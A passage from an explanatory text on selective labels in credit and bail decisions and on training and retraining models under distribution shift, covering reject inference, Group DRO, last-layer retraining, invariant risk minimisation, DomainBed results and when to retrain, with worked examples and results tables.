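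Xβ + ρσ λ(Zγ), where λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z).

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area to its left, which equals the probability of selection. The first step is to estimate γ from who was selected and calculate λ for each selected case. The second is to regress the outcome on X and λ together. The coefficient on λ absorbs the effect of selection, leaving β for the whole population.

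Suppose employers would offer women with a certain education $20 an hour on average, and ρσ is $2. Among women with a 90% chance of working, λ is 0.195, so those who work earn $20.39 on average. Among women with a 10% chance, λ is 1.755 and those who work earn $23.51, because only unusually good offers drew them into work. Regressing the workers' wages on λ gives a slope of $2 and an intercept of $20, which is the average offer to all the women, including those who don't work.

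This comparison needs a variable that changes the chance of working without changing the wage offered. The number of small children might qualify, if employers ignore it. Without such a variable, λ depends only on X, and the method can separate the two effects only through the exact shape of λ, which is nearly a straight line over much of its range. The result then depends on the bell-curve assumption.

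Some newer methods use the reverse, a "shadow variable" that predicts the outcome but has no further link to selection once the outcome and the other features are known. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in two credit datasets and found none that was usable. The reason is that any competent lender will use a feature that predicts default to choose borrowers, which links the feature to selection.

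### Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants

Credit analysts usually try to fill in the missing labels, a practice they call reject inference. The crudest version counts every rejected applicant as a default. In another version, called parcelling, analysts sort rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and assign defaults at random within each band. They must choose the default rate for each band, and they often set it higher than the rate among approved borrowers with similar scores.

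Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, found little evidence in earlier studies that these methods improved credit models, and many of those studies had no outcomes for rejected applicants to test against. The researchers also ranked a set of models by AUC on approved borrowers and again on a sample that included people the lender would normally reject. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so performance on approved borrowers was almost no guide to which model would do best on the wider sample.

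*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a fairer test, using unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers it had approved in the normal way. The researchers trained models on the normal approvals, with or without 18,047 rejected applications, and tested them on the random sample.

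Their own method, bias-aware self-learning, labels only some of the rejected applicants. It first discards those who least resemble approved applicants, because a model trained on approvals is unreliable for them, and those who most resemble approved applicants, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then labels only the applicants it scores as very safe or very risky, marking more as bad risks than as good ones. A stronger model is trained on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until it stops helping.

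| Training method | AUC | Bad loans if the lender approves the safest 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Count all rejected applicants as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-style model for yes/no outcomes | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Two-step Heckman with boosted trees | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

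The researchers tested nine corrections and ranked them on four measures, using a model that ignored rejected applicants as the baseline. Five ranked below the baseline, three ranked slightly above it, and only self-learning was clearly better. Heckman's method may have performed poorly because Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so little unrecorded information affected them. In simulations, Heckman's method did better than self-learning once staff overrode the model on more than 20% of applications. A lender therefore needs to know how its staff or software made past decisions before it picks a correction.

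### Evaluating a model on everyone who applied

Kozodoi and colleagues found that correcting the evaluation helped more than correcting the training. Their Bayesian evaluation gives each rejected applicant a probability of default, usually from an old credit score. It draws a random label from that probability, calculates the model's performance on approved and rejected applicants together, and averages the result over many draws. The table compares estimates with the model's actual performance on the random sample.

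| Evaluation method | Typical error in AUC | Typical error in the share of bad loans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers only | 0.123 | 3.6 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 3.2 |
| Doubly robust | Not applicable | 11.7 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 |

The doubly robust method did badly partly because it had to predict losses from 2,409 features, with no training data on the outcomes of rejected applicants. It also needed changes to work on credit data.

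The researchers then estimated profits using loan sizes and interest rates based on US statistics. Self-learning raised the return by up to 2.1 cents per dollar lent. Choosing the approval rate with Bayesian evaluation raised it by up to 5.7 cents.

Bayesian evaluation depends on the old scores being roughly right about rejected applicants. The strict officer approved only people with stable jobs but did not record job stability, so a score based on past loans would give everyone a 5% risk. The evaluation would repeat the error and report 5% instead of 15%. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, Bayesian evaluation became less accurate when hidden information drove approvals, but it was still more accurate than an evaluation on approved borrowers alone.

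### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

When several people make the decisions, one may reject an applicant whom another would have approved. If cases are assigned at random, each person's caseload is similar, and the lenient decision-makers provide labels for the kinds of applicants that strict ones reject.

The 2017 paper that named the selective labels problem used this idea in a method called contraction. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict one releases 700, of whom 120 miss their court date. To compare a model with the strict judge, researchers take the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and let the model detain the 200 it considers riskiest. If 90 of the remaining 700 missed court, the model would have had 30 fewer failures than the strict judge at the same release rate.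 Contraction cannot test what would happen if the model released any of the 100 people the lenient judge detained.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, went from testing models to training them. They treat the decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects who gets a label but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. This is the role that small children played in the wage example. Under one further condition, the default rate for applicants with features X is

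P(Y=1|X) = Cov(SY, officer | X) / Cov(S, officer | X).

With two officers, this is the difference in defaults per applicant divided by the difference in approval rates. Here are two pairs of officers who each see the same mix of applicants, half with stable jobs and half without.

| Officer | Approves, stable | Approves, unstable | Approval rate | Defaults per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
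| Strict | 100% | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Lenient | 100% | 60% | 80% | 10 |
| Cautious | 60% | 20% | 40% | 4 |
| Generous | 90% | 50% | 70% | 8.5 |

Comparing the cautious and generous officers gives (8.5 − 4)/(70 − 40) = 15%, which is correct. Comparing the strict and lenient officers gives 7.5/30 = 25%, which is the default rate of unstable applicants only, because all the extra approvals go to them. The further condition rules out this error. It holds, for example, if a more generous officer raises everyone's chance of approval by the same amount, whatever their unrecorded traits. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many real settings.

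The instrument also fails if lenient officers charge higher interest and higher interest causes defaults, because the choice of officer then affects the outcome through the interest rate as well as through the approval decision.

### Reporting a range

Without the further condition, each officer's record still limits the possible default rate. As in the earlier example, the strict officer's record is consistent with any rate from 2.5% to 52.5%, depending on how many rejected applicants would have defaulted. The lenient officer's record gives a range of 10% to 30%. The true rate must lie in both ranges, so the lender can narrow it to their overlap, which here is also 10% to 30%. LendingClub's 2012 figures, treated as the record of a single decision-maker, are consistent with any rate from 2% to 89%.

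Outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible values. If the strict officer's lender is sure that between 5% and 40% of rejected applicants would default, the overall default rate must lie between 5% and 22.5%.

Chen and colleagues also train models to minimize the worst-case error that such ranges allow. They tested this on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes by simulating ten loan officers and hiding the labels of the people those officers rejected. The worst-case method improved more on ordinary training when approvals depended more on hidden information. It even beat the exact formula when the formula's conditions held, probably because the formula relies on a ratio of two estimated covariances, which is unstable. Weighting by recorded features alone did about as well as no correction.

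Even a wide range can be enough to determine which of two rules is better. Suppose loan officers approved 80 of 100 similar applicants, and 60 of those 80 repaid. The lender's current rule would reject all 100. In the best case for that rule, the 20 applicants with missing outcomes would all have defaulted. The rule would still be wrong about 60 people, while a rule that approves everyone would be wrong about 40. If any of the 20 would have repaid, the advantage of approving everyone is even larger.

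*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends this reasoning to accuracy and fairness together. It fills in every missing label in the way most favorable to the current algorithm, then looks for a rule that still does better. If one exists, the method constructs a single alternative that, whatever the missing labels are, makes fewer errors in both of two groups, such as two racial groups, without widening the gap between their approval rates. This could matter in court, because US employment law can forbid a selection procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer as well. The October 2026 draft also derives confidence sets and a test for such alternatives, but these require that recorded features explain the selection and that everyone has some chance of being labeled. The draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

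### Buying labels with random approvals

A lender can avoid most of these assumptions by approving some of the people it would normally reject. Suppose the strict officer's decisions stay the same, but the lender approves a random 20% of the 500 applicants the officer turns down. Of these 100 extra loans, 25 default. Each of the 100 applicants had a one in five chance of approval, so the lender counts each loan five times, which makes 125 defaults. Adding the 25 defaults among the 500 applicants the officer approved gives 150 per 1,000 applicants, or 15%.

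A lottery decided who got these loans, so unrecorded traits didn't affect who was chosen, and the lender knows the propensity exactly because it set the odds. The lender therefore doesn't need to know that the officer was screening for stable jobs.

The labels are expensive. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $500, the 100 extra loans earn $7,500 and lose $12,500, for a net loss of $5,000. The officer's own 500 loans make $35,000, so the lottery costs a seventh of that profit. The resulting 15% estimate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Approving only 20 people would cost $1,000 but widen the margin to nearly 10 points. At Monedo, the random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have.

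Whether this is worthwhile depends on the default rate the lender might find. With these profits and losses, a loan breaks even at a default rate of 16.7%. If the rate is 25%, the officer was right to reject these applicants, but if it is 10%, the lender has been giving up an average of $40 on each of them.

Lotteries can also give the most important cases a higher chance of selection. Insurers usually investigate the claims that a model rates most likely to be fraudulent. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, argue that the model may then never learn how fraud depends on the features of a claim, because its training data keeps coming from similar claims. They propose choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, so that a claim rated at 20% is ten times as likely to be investigated as one rated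 at 2%. In simulations, this strategy led to the correct model, while always picking the most suspicious claims could fail to do so.

Repeated exploration can also make decisions unstable. If a lender retrains on weighted labels after each round, a few heavily weighted cases can change the model sharply, and the same applicant may be treated very differently from one month to the next. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, reduce this instability by also learning from the features of rejected applicants, which requires no labels. On real data, their method made more stable, fairer and more profitable decisions than an earlier method that used only labelled cases.

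### When a lottery is unacceptable

The case for random decisions is strongest when a mistake does little harm. A random tax audit or extra blood test is usually a small burden, but a random loan can leave a borrower with debts and a damaged credit record. US rules for most home mortgages require the lender to determine in good faith that the borrower can repay, so a lender can't use a lottery to approve people who fail that assessment.

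Releasing defendants on bail at random would endanger people who never agreed to take part in the experiment, including possible victims, and detaining defendants at random would be worse. A hospital could learn more about coma patients' chances of recovery by continuing life support at random against their families' wishes, but no ethics committee should allow it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* instead uses experts' guesses about whether such patients would have recovered.

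Where the law allows some discretion, an organisation can limit the lottery to borderline cases, on which its staff would often disagree. This reduces the expected harm and makes it easier to justify giving similar people different answers. But the new labels then cover only borderline cases, so the lender still has to rely on assumptions or report a range for the applicants everyone rejects.

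## Training models to withstand shifts in advance

Reweighting requires data from the target, and the corrections for selective labels require knowledge of past decisions. A team that doesn't yet know where people will use its model has neither, but can still try to train one that does reasonably well in every likely setting.

Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) minimises the average loss on the training data, which can leave a model vulnerable to shifts. Suppose a model has a 2% error rate on common cases, which make up 95% of the training data, and a 40% error rate on rare cases, which make up the other 5%. Its average error is 3.9%, but it would be 21% in a place where half the cases are rare. A change that cut the error on rare cases to 30% and raised the error on common cases to 3% would lower the average there to 16.5%. However, ERM would not favour this change,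 because it would raise the training average to 4.35%.

Such gaps often come from spurious correlations, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

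The standard test of this problem is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photos of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training data contains 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify about 95% of these photos correctly but misclassify every photo in the two small groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately.

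### Minimising the worst loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average with a worst case. Developers choose a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet, then look for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of [max over Q in 𝒬 of the expected loss of θ on Q].

The choice of 𝒬 matters most. If 𝒬 contains every distribution within a large distance of the training data, training may reduce the model's accuracy to protect against shifts that would never happen. If the distance is small, 𝒬 may leave out a realistic population in which a rare group has become common.

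Group DRO uses prior knowledge instead. Developers divide the training data into groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background, and 𝒬 contains every possible mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst group. The task is then to minimise

max over groups g of the average loss in g.

The training algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it draws an example from some group g, calculates the loss L, and updates

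q_g ← q_g × exp(ηL),

where η sets how fast the weights change. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 again, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to q_g. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. After ten updates each, the harder group has 73% of the weight. Once the model does equally well on both, the weights stop moving.

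Fixed weights can't adapt in this way. Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with sampling equally from every group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with Group DRO. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, it was 66.4% with ERM, 64.8% with equal sampling and 77.7% with Group DRO. Equal sampling did worse than ERM there, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

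Group DRO also needs strong regularisation. Like importance weights, it loses much of its effect once a network fits every training example, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, by training models to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people in the photos are men. With standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. When the penalty on large parameters was made 1,000 times stronger, the network could no longer fit every training example. Group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8% because it fitted the other groups at the expense of the rare one.

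Even then, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing. One Waterbirds model lost 15.4 points on the smallest group and 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that developers tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

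### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and developers may have to train the whole network several times to find good settings. Kirichenko and colleagues found a less demanding method by examining what an ERM network had learned. They trained one on Waterbirds and tested it on the same kinds of birds against plain grey backgrounds. Removing the original backgrounds raised its worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any examples from the two small groups, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight when combining features.

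A network's last layer does this combining. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network with ERM, discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The background doesn't predict the label in that dataset, so the new layer relies on the bird. Fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression, which takes minutes on one graphics processor even with more than a million images. DFR needs group labels only for the small dataset, which should be separate from the original training data.

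| Dataset | Misleading feature | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: Group DRO | Worst group: DFR | Average: ERM | Average: DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Online comments | Mentions of a social group | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

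The table's averages use the training data's mix of groups, in which the misleading feature helps prediction. If deployment had the same mix, DFR would raise the Waterbirds model's error rate from 1.9% to 5.8%. DFR is worth using if the rare groups may become common or if errors on them are especially serious.

A new last layer can use only what the rest of the network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images that paired a simple handwritten digit with a photo of a car or truck. The network learned enough about the vehicles for a new last layer to tell them apart reliably when the correlation between digit and label was 99%, but not when it was perfect.

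### What replications found

Group DRO's result on Waterbirds has held up. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, report worst-group accuracies of 62.6% for ERM, 90.6% for Group DRO and 90.2% for a version of DFR. But they also tested a shift within CelebA's smallest group, blond men, by keeping only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the standard test.

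This happens because Group DRO's 𝒬 allows new mixtures of the training groups but no change within them. Jo and colleagues also allow small changes in the network's internal representation of each example, with larger changes allowed for smaller groups. That raised accuracy on the men with glasses to 72.1%, still well below the standard result.

They also point out that Waterbirds labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, Group DRO scored 94.1%. A difference of one or two percentage points between methods on the original dataset therefore means little.

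Very small groups cause more trouble. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used datasets of 1,000 images, in which each rare group had eight images for training and two for validation. For the first two datasets, the table shows results on versions with two rare groups, as accuracy averaged over the four groups with equal weight. The follicle dataset was larger, and its smallest group had 93 training images.

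| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% |

With two validation images from a rare group, a model's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so developers can hardly tell which settings work best. Delzer and Bender's comparison also put both DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. They reused training images for DFR, applied Group DRO to networks that had already finished training, and started those networks from random parameters instead of pretrained ones.

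The most consistent method in their study generates altered versions of training images that change the model's answer. An expert then checks whether the true class has changed, and if it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The method needs no group labels, but in the experiments the "expert" was another model trained on balanced data, which a real team would not have.

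Group labels are hard to obtain when nobody knows what the misleading feature is. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups by clustering maps of which parts of each image the model relied on, but this did not produce usable labels on four of their nine datasets. Other methods treat the examples that a first model gets wrong as likely members of the rare groups and give them more weight in a second round of training. But Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all of these methods still use group labels to choose their settings.

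### Matching features across places

Another family of methods tries to learn features that work the same way everywhere. Some of the theory behind them comes from a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For a two-class problem,

target error ≤ source error + D + λ.

The divergence D is the largest difference, for any pair of models of the chosen type, between how often the two disagree on source data and how often they disagree on target data. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of that type can achieve.

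The proof of the bound compares the trained model with the model that achieves λ. The two models can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most D higher. The trained model's target error is at most the target disagreement rate plus the other model's target error, and combining these inequalities gives the bound.

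Domain-adversarial training, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues developed, tries to reduce D. A shared network turns each input into features. One branch predicts the label from these features, and another, the adversary, predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the shared network so that the label stays easy to predict but the adversary does no better than chance. The method needs either unlabelled target data or several sources to make indistinguishable. Simpler versions match only the means and covariances of the features across domains, or minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the domains' features.

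Making D small does not keep λ small, and nobody can measure λ without target labels. Matching can therefore do harm when class proportions differ. In the hospital example, 10% of patients were sick before the outbreak and 50% during it. If the features match perfectly, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of patients, a, in both periods. Its error is at least |a − 10%| before the outbreak and at least |a − 50%| during it, so the two errors add up to at least 40%. The original model's errors, 7.5% and 17.5%, add up to 25%. Perfect matching therefore reduces D to zero but raises λ from at most 25% to at least 40%.

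*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes two other situations in which these methods struggle. The match is unreliable when there are few unlabelled target cases, and the network learns shortcuts that don't carry over to the target when the source contains strong spurious correlations.

### Looking for stable relationships

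Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which dates from 2019, compares how features relate to the label instead of how common they are. It needs labelled data from several environments, such as hospitals or years. It looks for features φ(x) and a single classifier w such that, in every environment e,

w has the lowest possible loss among all classifiers that use φ(x).

Suppose 95% of waterbirds in one park's photos are on water, but only 70% in another's. The best weight to give the background then differs between the parks, so a classifier can be the best in both only if it uses the bird alone.

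Such stable features are not necessarily causes of the label, though people often describe them that way. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) give a counterexample in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. Ten yes/no inputs determine the label, except that hidden noise flips it 20% of the time. Feature W reveals the noise almost perfectly in two sources but is useless in the target. Feature Z is an effect of the label, like a symptom of a disease, and arises by the same process everywhere.

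| What the classifier uses | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

A team that chose the classifier with the lowest average source error would pick the one that fails in the target. Using only the causes would avoid that failure but produce five times as many target errors as using Z. To use Z safely, the team would need to know that the process that generates it will stay the same, and they can't establish that from the source data alone.

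### Why careful ordinary training is hard to beat

Evidence that these methods work on new data is weak. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a test suite called DomainBed and used it to compare nine methods, including ERM, Group DRO, domain-adversarial training and IRM. DomainBed has seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photos, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The study trained each method on all domains but one and tested it on the one left out. It tried the same number of settings for every method and repeated the whole experiment three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

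No method clearly beat carefully tuned ERM. On four of the datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ERM results with the best in earlier papers.

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Tuned ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The result of this second comparison is partly due to a larger network than most earlier studies of PACS and VLCS had used. This supports the paper's main point that researchers had credited special methods with gains that had other causes. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) likewise attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

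One source of inconsistency is how researchers choose a method's settings. A team preparing for an unknown place has no validation data from it. The team can validate on held-out data from the training domains, which assumes that the new place is similar to them, or on each training domain in turn after training on the others, which assumes that the new place differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from each other. Some earlier researchers did not explain how they chose their settings and may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

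Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, which used records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. They trained models on data from 2008 to 2016, treating groups of years as environments, and tested them on data from 2017 to 2019. IRM, Group DRO and three feature-matching methods had AUCs within 0.05 of ERM's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. For the methods that add a penalty to the loss, tuning tended to produce penalties so small that training hardly differed from ERM, and larger penalties didn't help.

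Training on newer data helped more. The AUC of an ERM model trained only on data from 2008 to 2010 fell by up to 0.09 by the last period. Adding records from 2011 to 2016 raised AUC by up to 0.049, and training on the last period itself raised it by up to 0.071 more.

These results are consistent with Group DRO's success on Waterbirds, where developers know the misleading feature, use it to define the groups and test on the same groups. Images in a new style or data from a later year may not be any mixture of the training groups, so good performance on the worst training group doesn't guarantee good performance on the new data.

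The available environments may also be too similar. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure their diversity by a number γ, the largest typical difference between environments in a misleading feature, given the stable ones. If γ is zero, it may be impossible to tell stable features from misleading ones even with unlimited data. Otherwise, in a simple linear model where the environments vary in every misleading direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

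1 / (number of environments × γ²).

Doubling the number of equally diverse environments halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

Zhou and colleagues also constructed problems in which an exhaustive search could find the stable feature from a manageable amount of data, but would take too long to be practical. They show that if an unproved assumption about the difficulty of a related problem is true, no fast algorithm can find the feature. These problems are worst cases, and real data may be easier. The researchers recommend measuring diversity before attributing a failure to the method.

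### Broad pretraining and varied data

For most teams, the practical approach is to start from a broadly pretrained model and train it on data in which the misleading features vary. All the Waterbirds results above came from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, so the networks already had features for both birds and backgrounds. In most of Jiao and colleagues' photo experiments, pretraining made more difference than reweighting. DomainBed's strong ERM models were also pretrained, and on most datasets they were trained on images with random crops, flips and colour changes. Such changes help most when they resemble the differences between the old domains and the new one.

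Developers can also vary a feature directly. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a method that cuts out the object in each training photo and uses an image generator to create four new backgrounds for it. If a team did this for the Waterbirds dataset, kept the original photos and gave half of the new versions land backgrounds, the share of waterbirds on land would rise from 5% to 41%. But the team has to know that the background is the problem, and a hospital can't alter its patients' records this way, so it has to collect records from other places.

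Training on varied data helps more when it updates the whole network rather than only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models trained only on ordinary photos with models also trained on copies with altered textures. Full training on both sets raised accuracy on corrupted photos from 39.8% to 45.7% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 1.4 points. Retraining only the last layer on the same mixture gave 40.7% accuracy on corrupted photos.

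Pretrained models can still rely on shortcuts. The best vision-language model tested in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) scored 37.9% on questions built around spurious correlations. Newer models may do better, but a large and varied training set can still contain misleading patterns.

Developers of language models also want good behaviour to carry over to situations unlike those in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared several kinds of training data on older Claude models and found that training that conveyed principles carried over further than training on examples that resembled the test, a set of fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though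 this data resembled the test less. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

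## Updating models and their uncertainty after deployment

Even a model trained to withstand distribution shift can lose accuracy after deployment. Its operators can then retrain it, adjust its predicted probabilities, let it adapt to incoming data, or have it express more uncertainty and pass difficult cases to a person.

### When retraining pays for itself

Retraining costs money, staff time and some risk of releasing a worse model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh this against the cost of errors. If each retraining costs c, each error costs e and the model makes N predictions a month, the total cost is

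eN × (r × number of retrainings + sum of the monthly error rates), where r = c/(eN).

If retraining costs $20,000, each error costs $50 and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month, then r, the retraining cost divided by what a month of entirely wrong predictions would cost, is 0.04. Retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by four percentage points for one month, or by one point for four months. If the error rate rises by d every month after a retraining, the cheapest interval between retrainings is about √(2r/d) months, which is four months when the error rate rises by half a point a month (d = 0.005).

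An alarm for distribution shift does not depend on r. In experiments by Regol and colleagues, policies that retrained the model at every alarm did this far too often when retraining was expensive. Their method uses the record of past models, of which there are usually no more than 10 to 20, to forecast the error rates of the current model and a retrained one. It had lower total costs than the alternatives on seven datasets.

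### Schedules and triggers

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining after an alarm. In the main experiment, each stream had 10,000 artificial cases, and the relationship between inputs and labels changed halfway through. Every policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took effect only after a delay. The table gives average accuracy after the change.

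| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN detects a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The triggers lost mainly because they used their retraining budget poorly. When delays were short, the error threshold reacted to random noise and used up all its retrainings before an abrupt change came. Longer delays raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, because it could not start another retraining while one was in progress. ADWIN often missed gradual changes. A trigger that kept some retrainings in reserve might do better, but Dasari did not test one. The triggers' lead under recurring changes could be due to chance.

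The time it takes to train and release a model also limits how often it can be retrained. If this takes 520 steps and a new model is due every 500, every second retraining has to be skipped.

Evidence from hospitals is mixed. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years of the model's use at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The model gives each child in the emergency department a probability of admission, and the sum of these probabilities predicts how many beds the hospital will need that day. The hospital admits about 38 children a day from the department.

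| Retraining | AUC | Average error in beds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computing. Longer gaps between retraining barely affected how well the model ranked patients, which AUC measures, but made its probabilities much less accurate, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed most of the decline in performance.

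In research by Sharon Davis and colleagues on kidney injury after a heart procedure, a model updated only when monitoring triggered a change gave more accurate probabilities than one retrained every year. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, they retrained the monitored model once and recalibrated it twice in six years.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, found a compromise between yearly retraining and no updates, using data on 1.35 million loans. Yearly retraining gave an average AUC of 0.661, and no updates gave 0.608. A trigger that led to one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years gave 0.641. The comparison is biased in the trigger's favor because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same years on which they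 scored it. They also assumed that a lender knows each year's defaults by the next year, although many loans take longer to default.

### Updating after every case

Dasari also tested models that made a small update after every labelled case. With these updates, accuracy on the artificial data was about 77% under every retraining policy, including never retraining. This suggests that continuous updating can make the retraining schedule unimportant, but Dasari used a simple linear model that received each label immediately.

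Adjusting a model's forecasts using past outcomes can make them worse instead of better when those outcomes arrive late. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, adjusted the forecasts of three large time-series models this way. Each forecast covered 96 future steps, so its full outcome was known only 96 steps later. Under two realistic rules for when outcomes become available, the adjusted forecasts were worse than the original model's in 29 of 30 comparisons.

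Continuous updating can also hide a lasting change from the people monitoring the model. In the same study, the updated model's errors soon returned to normal after such a change, while the original model's errors stayed high. Teams can therefore keep an unchanged copy running in the background for comparison.

### How much old data to keep

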